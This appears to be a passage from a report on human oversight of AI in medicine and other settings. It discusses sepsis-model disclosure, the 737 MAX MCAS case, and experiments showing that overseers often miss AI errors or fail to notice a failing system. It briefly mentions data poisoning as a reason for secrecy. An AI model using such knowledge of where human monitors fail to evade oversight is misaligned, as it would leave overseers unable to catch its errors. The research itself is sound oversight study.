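Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the first version disappointed. One is that it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by flagging infections that doctors already suspected. Epic also compared the model's predictions with a definition of sepsis that was not based on clinical criteria. A hospital that saw only the AUROC could not have noticed either problem.

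Epic's figures for the second version were largely accurate, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But an accurate AUROC leaves out most of what a nurse needs to know. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. At these settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, depending on the site. A higher AUROC didn't guarantee a higher share. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, but only 20% of its flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, but 26% of its flagged patients had sepsis because the condition was more common there.

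The Boston results show how an overall figure can hide weaker performance in one group of patients. The overall AUROC was 0.89 under the definition Epic uses for training. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. A ward nurse who had read only the overall figure would trust the scores too much.

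The four-site figures also exclude patients who already had sepsis by the end of their first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour if no blood count is available yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. A nurse in an emergency department needs to know that the absence of an alert in that hour is not evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

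Even a better version does not solve the problem for overseers. In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The article by Wong and colleagues cites a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as its source for Epic's own test results on the second version.

### What the deployer knows and the developer does not

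To work out the right threshold for Michigan, Epic would have needed the hospital to supply patient data, its working definition of sepsis, and some idea of how many false alarms its nurses could handle. Before the Boston hospitals could train the model, their staff had to match each of its inputs to the way their records stored it.

A developer also needs to know what people do with the output. Suppose a company tests its bleeding detector as a way to move urgent scans up the list, and a hospital starts using clean results to send patients home sooner. When the detector misses a chronic haematoma, the patient now goes home with a bleed instead of facing a short delay. The manual should now make that weakness more prominent, but the developer has no reason to revise it unless the hospital reports the new use.

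Developers often don't know how their models are used. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies on the transparency index, told Wan and colleagues that deployers do not tell them how much people use their models or for what. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on HubSpot's Breeze platform as a joint product. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customer cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

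Deployers also have reasons to withhold information from developers. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI tools for software development. The tools did poorly on in-house programming languages, hardware and definitions, which rarely appear in training data. Confidentiality rules often stopped companies from sending such material to an outside supplier. Some instead ran smaller models on their own computers and accepted weaker performance. The interviewees were recruited through professional networks, and the sample is too small to show how common this is.

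### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Epic may not have known how badly its first model would do in Michigan, but Boeing knew about the flight-control function that contributed to two crashes of its 737 MAX and kept it out of the pilots' manual. Although the function involved no AI, official investigators traced in unusual detail how information about it failed to reach the pilots who had to intervene.

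The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 a faulty reading on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots kept pulling the nose back up until they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered it on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

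In its 2020 final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would react within four seconds. The company did not give the test result to its customers or to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

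In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual, and the FAA agreed. By then Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and increased how far it could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about this change and approved the omission based on an older, weaker version.

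Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving to the MAX, and describing a new function in the manual might have led the FAA to require them.

The pilots also lacked a cue that the airlines thought they had. Boeing had designed a light to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In 2017 its engineers discovered that the light worked only on aircraft with an optional feature that most of the fleet did not have. Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash.

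The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's tests in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the tail, but not the failed sensor that might cause it. A failed sensor also sets off warnings about speed and altitude and shakes the control column. Boeing therefore had not measured how pilots would cope with the tail movement, the warnings and the shaking at the same time.

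It is harder to say how much a better manual would have helped. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from a third pilot, they cut the power to the tail motor and landed safely, although none of them knew about MCAS. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power, so the next crew never learned what had worked. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing guidance on MCAS, poor maintenance and the system's design among the factors that contributed to the crash.

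After that crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting the power, and Boeing described MCAS to the airlines. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. Flight data indicate that they switched the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Being told about MCAS was not enough for pilots who had seconds to act amid several alarms. When the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required not only simulator training but also that Boeing make MCAS compare both sensors and activate only once per event.

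### Reasons for withholding

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than Boeing had. Google told Wan and colleagues that exact figures for computing power could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. It also argued that details of its training data could help people poison that data by planting harmful material where the company will collect it. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 indicators.

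These arguments mostly concern how a company built its model, whereas an overseer needs to know where the model fails. A list of failures can be sensitive too, since a job applicant who knew which answers a scoring tool overrates could give those answers. That is a reason to give the list to the municipality in confidence rather than publish it. But confidentiality becomes a problem if the recruiter later has to explain a decision to a candidate and is not allowed to mention the weakness that affected it.

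Wan and colleagues suggest that a company may also avoid reporting risks because doing so could make it easier to sue. A developer that writes down a weakness creates evidence that it knew about it, but can also show later that it warned its customers, so reporting could help or hurt its legal position.

Cost is a more convincing objection. A developer cannot run a study at every hospital, and testing each type of patient separately requires far more labelled cases than producing one overall figure. Cost excuses a developer for not measuring performance at every hospital or for every type of patient, but not for publishing only the average when it already has the breakdown.

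The spread of scores also suggests that secrecy is not always necessary. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which is highly sensitive security information. One company declined to take part because it thought such transparency was inappropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses, but the three top scorers also sell to other businesses.

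### Contracts, local tests and shared records

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. A developer that refuses to release its source code or its full data could still provide a structured test set, a representative sample, controlled access to logs, or a supervised test. A supervised test on 200 of the hospital's own scans might be more useful to it than the code.

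Testing on the developer's computers can leave most of the work to the outsider. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI let the newspaper's side search its training data on computers that OpenAI provided. After more than 150 hours of work, the newspaper lost the programs and results on one of the machines, and each side blamed the other. A deployer that accepts such testing should therefore agree in advance who keeps the results.

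Contracts can also cover updates. One company that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied needed old model versions to remain available so that it could reproduce earlier results, and this came up in its dealings with outside suppliers. A practitioner in a safety-regulated company told the researchers that anyone using a tool in such work has to know its "bugs" and "weaknesses". A hospital could ask for notice before each update, results by patient group for the old and new versions, and a period to run both. Large hospital groups may get such terms, but a single municipality that buys a standard product has much less bargaining power.

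Local validation depends less on the developer's goodwill. The Boston hospitals let the sepsis model score patients for more than five months without showing the scores to clinicians, then compared the scores with patients' outcomes. This gave them error rates for their own patients before anyone relied on an alert. It also required analysts and many patients. The group's two smallest hospitals had 11,215 visits in that time, with 102 sepsis cases by one definition and only 19 by another, too few for a reliable estimate of how often alerts are right. A validation also becomes out of date when the model changes. Running the same past cases through each new version would at least show which results have changed, but not how the new version handles kinds of patients missing from those cases.

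Small hospitals could learn more by pooling results. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied each analysed their own records and combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. The same approach could answer the question about chronic subdural haematomas. Geneva saw eight in three months, so twenty similar hospitals would see about 160, enough to estimate a detection rate of 25% to within about seven percentage points. The hospitals would have to record the type of each bleed in the same way, and somebody, most naturally the developer, would have to collect the counts and send every hospital the result. Each hospital could then decide whether to include the figure in staff training or show it next to the flag on the radiologist's screen.

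## What happens when the overseer is shown more about the system

Suppose the hospital does put the detection rate for chronic subdural haematomas next to the flag. The radiologist learns something useful but has one more thing to read on every scan. For at least a decade, researchers have tested whether people decide better when a system shows them more than its result. Some displays helped people catch the system's mistakes, many made no difference, and a few made people worse at catching them.

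### Three causes of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret. The people looking at it may lack the technical training to understand it. The model may also be opaque because of how machine learning works and its scale.

These causes need different remedies. Disclosure is enough to end secrecy, as when the municipality made its supplier reveal which candidates human evaluators had scored. A radiologist who received the bleeding detector's source code would also need training, or a colleague who can read code. Even with that help, she could not tell from the code why the tool flagged a patch of calcium as blood. A neural network computes its result from a huge collection of numerical weights set during training, and a single weight rarely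 corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise. Even the engineers who built the tool may be unable to explain a particular false alarm.

However, a model's complexity is a poor reason to withhold its error rates, because anyone with enough labelled scans can calculate the detection rate for each type of bleed without understanding how the model works.

### What an overseer can see

Researchers have developed several kinds of display that give information about a single output without revealing the whole model. The table shows them applied to the flagged head scan.

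| Display | What the radiologist would see | An error it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | "Bleed, 62%" | A borderline result | Errors made with high confidence |
| Feature attribution | How far each input, such as age or blood pressure, raised or lowered the score | Reliance on something irrelevant | Whether relevant inputs led to a wrong answer |
| Highlighted image region | A heatmap over part of the scan | A reaction to something outside the brain | Whether the bright spot is blood or calcium |
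| Counterfactual | The smallest change to the scan that would remove the flag | A result that depends on a trivial detail | Whether the flag is right for the actual scan |
| Similar past cases | Earlier scans with their final reports | A match with patients quite unlike hers | Whether this patient differs in some way the match ignores |
| Written reasons | A step-by-step argument for a bleed | A step that contradicts the image | Whether the model really reached its answer this way |

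Most of these displays describe how the model reached an output, but a model can reach right and wrong outputs in much the same way. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for explanations in medical AI, warns that the inputs that contribute most to correct predictions may overlap with those behind incorrect ones. If a dense area near the dura drives both the true flags and the false ones, pointing to it won't help the radiologist tell them apart. The checklist recommends comparing the most influential inputs across correct and incorrect predictions. A safety officer could do that with months of records, but a radiologist couldn't do it from one scan.

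Researchers have often measured whether people like an explanation, but people can like an explanation that doesn't help them find errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 lay people saw either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But an overseer needs to trust correct outputs more than incorrect ones, which a general rise in trust doesn't achieve.

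Interpretability researchers try to work out more directly what a model's internal activity represents. If their work gave the radiologist an explanation such as "the model responded to a bright rim", that explanation could also be wrong. She could check whether the scan shows a rim, but not whether the model had responded to it. Someone with access to the model would have to measure how often such explanations are right before a hospital could use them as a cue.

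### Vehicle operators and apartment prices

Some encouraging early results came from military research. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles on simulated missions. A software agent recommended a plan and a second choice for each mission. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Each participant worked with three displays. The first gave basic information about the plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its predictions and how uncertain they were. Participants performed better the more information they saw, and neither their workload nor their response time increased.

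The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that the participants were college students. It also describes a follow-up by Stowers and colleagues, in which performance was again best with the fullest display, but people took longer to respond. A likely reason for the gains is that participants had something to compare the agent's reasoning with. For example, an operator who knows what the commander wants can see when the agent has planned around a constraint that doesn't matter.

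In another study from the same review, participants guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour. Giving the reason reduced complacency and improved route choices, but people who also saw the age did about as badly as those given no reason. The reviewers suspect that the age was hard to interpret, since fog reported an hour ago may or may not have lifted. In a second experiment, where participants also had information about the alternative route, the reasons helped little and seemed to harm people prone to complacency.

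In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues removed all three causes of opacity and still found that people missed errors. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some participants saw these amounts and others did not, and the model used either two features or eight. The versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

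The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, the last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's workings gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who had the black box (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices typical of the United States as a whole, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates were not reliably different in their distance from the model's price. People with no model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

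Participants who saw the workings of the two-feature model understood it, and were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to adopt its predicted price unchanged.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the model's workings distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those shown the transparent version then corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of transparency essentially disappeared. The note contained nothing about the model, only a fact about the apartment that all the participants could have worked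 out from the bedroom and bathroom counts in front of them.

### Doctors, and the pooled results

Studies with doctors have mostly tested explanations that highlight regions of an image. In one experiment that the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a highlighted region was added to the prediction, but that last gain was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues reported in 2023 that image explanations also failed to protect clinicians from a biased model. The evidence is thin, since the review classed only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

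Some experiments that find a benefit from explanations could not have shown whether explanations also lead people to accept wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain from explanations, but the researchers included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation they acknowledge. When all the advice is right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. A hospital that ran its own trial this way would not learn whether its radiologists could recognize when the AI had flagged a scan wrongly.

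*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

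This comparison is strict, because a team can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, which may be what a hospital cares about. But the pattern is a concern for human oversight, because AI has improved greatly since these experiments and now outperforms people on many more tasks. On those tasks, an overseer improves the results only if she can identify the minority of outputs that are wrong.

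### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

People's accuracy can stay the same while the kind of mistake they make changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for such changes using sensitivity and criterion, the measures of signal detection theory. They gave 290 people in the United Kingdom sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets contained misleading words, so people could accept a false theme or reject a real one. The AI's help came from stored GPT-4 outputs, chosen to be right 70% of the time.

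Each person worked under one of five designs. The table shows how much each design lowered the criterion (the amount of evidence people needed before they accepted a theme) compared with people who had no AI.

| Design | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
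| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the designs. However, people who saw an explanation needed the least evidence to say yes, a difference that can't be seen from accuracy alone. The design without a recommendation left the criterion about where it was without AI, but people took 48.5 seconds per decision on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

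For example, someone with a sensitivity of 1.5 on the usual scale who starts from the study's baseline criterion of 1.16 accepts 34% of real themes and 2.8% of false ones. After the shift of 0.34, she accepts 47% of real themes and 5.8% of false ones, so if the themes were suspects in a criminal case, she would accuse about twice as many innocent people.

Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The baseline criterion was very cautious, and a lower one would help where a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it often is with bleeding in the brain. The criterion in this study also concerned accepting a theme. Because the AI could recommend rejecting a theme, the results don't directly show that explanations make people override an AI less. Each phase had only ten decisions, too few to measure one person's criterion well.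 A hospital could still use the method by counting missed bleeds and accepted false flags separately before and after it changes a display.

### A fairness chart for parole decisions

An overseer may also have to notice that a system treats groups of people differently. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart designed to help overseers do this. Forty-eight Americans without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole to people described in profiles adapted from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and the chart, which showed the size and direction of the AI's racial bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

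The AI was simulated, and its recommendations were right exactly half the time. The researchers generated the charts at random, half showing high bias and half showing low. Neither the recommendations nor the charts could therefore help participants decide more accurately, and accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. The researchers measured fairness by the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. This gap fell from 26.6 percentage points to 11.1, and they conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

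The number of decisions offers a simpler explanation. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. Someone who judges only four people from each group will often do better on one group by luck, but the gap due to luck tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. The last column of the table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, assuming independent decisions.

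| Condition | Decisions per person | Accuracy | Reported gap between races | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 60.2% | 26.6 | 27 |
| With AI recommendation | 16 | 59.4% | 16.7 | 19 |
| With recommendation and chart | 32 | 59.8% | 11.1 | 14 |

The reported gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate expected from chance. The gaps between men and women shrink in the same way, from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions in each condition would not matter, but this calculation suggests they could account for the whole effect. An experiment with equal numbers would settle the question.

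They also report that 63% of decisions to deny parole were right with the chart, against 45% when people decided alone. The 45% is odd because half the candidates had gone on to reoffend, so denying parole at random would be right half the time, and these participants were better than random overall. Perhaps the calculation gave a score of zero to people who never denied parole, and there would be more of them with eight decisions than with 32.

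Other results don't depend on the number of decisions in this way. People agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it (57% and 59%). They rated the system's usability at 65 out of 100 with the chart and 73 with the recommendation alone. Even after an introductory video, they correctly identified the amount of bias shown in the charts 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. People misread the chart so often that it would be a weak safeguard even if it did change their decisions.

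### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Language models can give their reasons in prose, which is easier to read than a chart. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two images. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

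The radiologists who saw the model's reasoning did best, with accuracy 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI and 7.2 points higher than with the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors, but their breakdown of the cases supports a narrower claim.

| What the radiologists saw | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
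|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists accepted far fewer wrong answers when shown the reasoning than when shown the list of five, but there was no visible difference between the reasoning and the bare diagnosis. The advantage of radiologists who saw the reasoning came from agreeing more often with right answers and from getting better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice. But the reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format.

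The reasoning was also wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the 30% is based on very few diagnoses. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person lowers performance in that situation. The clearest practical result is that showing doctors a list of five options is risky. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so a doctor stops thinking about a sixth.

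### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, suggests a reason for this mixed record. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't make this possible.

Their main example is a maze that an AI reports can be solved. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the path, she can trace it and quickly see whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, where finding a solution may take an enormous search but checking one is quick.

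Suppose an overseer takes 60 seconds to redo a case herself and the AI is right 80% of the time. If a display lets her check an answer in 10 seconds, she can check every answer and redo only the wrong ones, which takes an average of 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 seconds per case instead of 60. The display saves her time as long as a check takes less than 48 seconds.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if a person can check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and classifies the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If she knew only that the AI was right 10% of the time, she would sensibly ignore it.

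Highlighting part of a source can let a reader check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns only that the review contains some praise, since the critic may have gone on to call the film terrible.

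Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but people did equally well when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the gain can't clearly be attributed to the explanations. The division is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves when the results were already published, and someone else might have judged a few of the explanations differently.

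Several of the other experiments fit the argument. Seeing how the apartment model worked gave people no way to check a price, and a randomly generated chart could not confirm a parole decision. Mercado's operators, however, could compare the agent's reasoning with their orders. The note about unusual layouts fits less well, because it helped even though it gave people no way to verify anything. The ILIV-SHAP highlights of information people usually lacked also helped, with one of the two models that Guo and colleagues tested. Apparently a display can also help by directing attention to a case or fact that deserves it, even if the overseer then has to check it unaided.

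The argument implies that a heatmap helps a radiologist much more with flags than with clean results. When the tool flags a scan, the heatmap is like a path drawn through the maze, since she can look at the marked spot and judge whether it is blood. A clean result has no spot to mark, so she can confirm it only by reading the whole scan. The haematomas that the Geneva tool missed would be among the clean results, so a better heatmap would not help her find them. If she were warned that the tool often overlooks older bleeds, she would at least know which patients' scans to read most carefully.

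Many decisions depend on predictions that can't be checked at the time, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or an applicant will be good at the job. Fok and Weld argue that people should then rely on whichever they can expect to do better on that sort of case, the human or the AI, and that it is unfair to judge them by how a single case turned out. An overseer in this position needs the system's record on similar cases more than an explanation of its latest output.

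*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows what checking an AI's output demands of a person. The experiment asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. The screen always showed the original table below each suggested figure, along with the rules for what counted as correct.

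People rejected the suggestion 82% of the time when it contained a wrong digit, and about 77% of the time when it was a real number from the wrong year or category. They rejected it only 31% of the time when the number matched the table but broke one of the rules, for example by not covering the whole company. In another case, only 21% of people accepted a correct suggestion, which they could recognize as correct only if they knew two ways of counting the emissions from purchased electricity. Each kind of error appeared in very few tables, so the exact percentages could change with other examples.

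Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these failures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, both right and wrong, with little effect on accuracy. Comparing two numbers takes only patience, but the reviewers had to understand emissions accounting to notice that a number in the right cell was still the wrong answer, and no display of the AI's workings would have taught them emissions accounting.

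## The overseer's own knowledge of the subject

An overseer can recognize a cue as evidence of an error only if they know what a right answer looks like. The people who reviewed emissions figures for Beck and colleagues missed errors that a specialist in emissions accounting could have noticed on the same screen.

### Subject, system and setting

A radiologist looking at a bright spot under a heatmap needs knowledge of the subject, in this case how blood and calcium appear on a CT scan. It also helps her to know the system's typical errors, such as the Geneva tool's tendency to flag thickened dura. She needs to know the local setting too, for example that the hospital replaced its scanner last week or has started sending patients home after a clean result.

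A radiologist who oversees an AI tool for reading brain scans learns about the subject, the tool and the setting in different ways. The subject takes years of training and practice. A colleague could explain the tool's typical errors in an hour, provided somebody has measured them. The setting keeps changing, so somebody has to tell her about each change. A famous neuroradiologist on her first day at the hospital might read scans better than anyone there and still not know about the new scanner. The engineer who built the tool may know its errors thoroughly but be unable to recognise a small bleed.

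Even the wording of a fact about the system can affect whether people use that fact. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples with different proportions of dark and light cells, with recommendations from an AI. One group learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another learned the same fact worded as correct 80% of the time, and a third learned nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI's advice was wrong, the three groups' error rates in the first phase were 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively. Mentioning the errors probably made people look at the samples more carefully, which is enough to catch a mistake when anyone can see the right answer.

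### Heart sounds and a failing AI

A randomised experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 tested whether doctors notice when an AI begins to fail (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). According to Neely's (2026) commentary on the experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control*, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%.

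The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% in the final block, where the AI was wrong every time. A doctor who always followed the AI would have scored zero, so the physicians rejected more than half of its answers. Their knowledge of heart sounds presumably gave them some protection against its errors.

Far fewer realised that the system had failed. Six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that it had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly. Even if those 18 had classified every sound in the final block correctly, the other 30 would have had to get about a third of the sounds right for the group to reach its average. Some doctors must therefore have corrected the AI repeatedly without concluding that anything was wrong with it. Such a doctor protects some of her patients but has no reason to report the system or stop using it.

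One group formed their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique called cognitive forcing that people often propose as a remedy for automation bias. In the final block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 doctors, chance may account for part of that gap, but the result does not support the technique. By contrast, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who estimated apartment prices before seeing a model's prediction corrected its mistakes better. Perhaps most people have a fair idea of how much a third bathroom adds to a price, whereas even doctors find heart sounds difficult and easily give up an uncertain first opinion.

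The study used a laboratory task that tested one skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the researchers call their results initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do, which makes the result more worrying because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one. The researchers favour having the deployer monitor the AI across thousands of decisions.

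### Experts and non-experts given wrong advice

Experts resist wrong advice better than non-experts, but by less than one might hope. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was wrong in two. The researchers told some of the doctors that the advice came from an AI, but human experts had written all of it, so the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2021.

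Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases in which they received wrong advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Overall, the radiologists misdiagnosed about half of these cases and the other doctors about 62%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who misdiagnosed both cases "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of misdiagnosing each case, a quarter of them would misdiagnose both, which is close to the 28% observed.

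The radiologists did recognise poor advice, rating it well below right advice, and the gap was more than twice as large as among the other doctors. They also rated advice lower if they thought it came from an AI, but this did not affect their own accuracy. Wrong advice was especially damaging when disease lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers of X-rays often miss it. A radiologist who always checks those places can catch such an error without knowing anything about the AI.

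In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a supposed AI misled even very experienced radiologists. When the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 25% of mammograms correctly, little better than the beginners' 20%. Experience made more difference when the suggested category was too high. On the researchers' scale of bias, beginners then scored 4.0, moderately experienced radiologists 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2.

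The evidence is less consistent across medicine. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 11 studies of whether expertise affects how clinicians respond to an AI's recommendations. Four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. But overall agreement is a poor measure of oversight quality, because an expert who rejects more wrong advice and accepts more right advice than a novice could still agree with the AI just as often.

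Expertise can also lead people to reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looked for signs of early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first decision to an incorrect one even though the AI's suggestion was correct (p = 0.042). This happened in few cases, and the reason is unclear.

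### Learning the system's errors from results

A doctor who doesn't know how often a system is wrong might try to find out by watching what happens to her patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with a fictitious disease and drug, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each of 105 doctors saw 60 imaginary patients and decided whether to give each one the drug. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After every decision, the doctor saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

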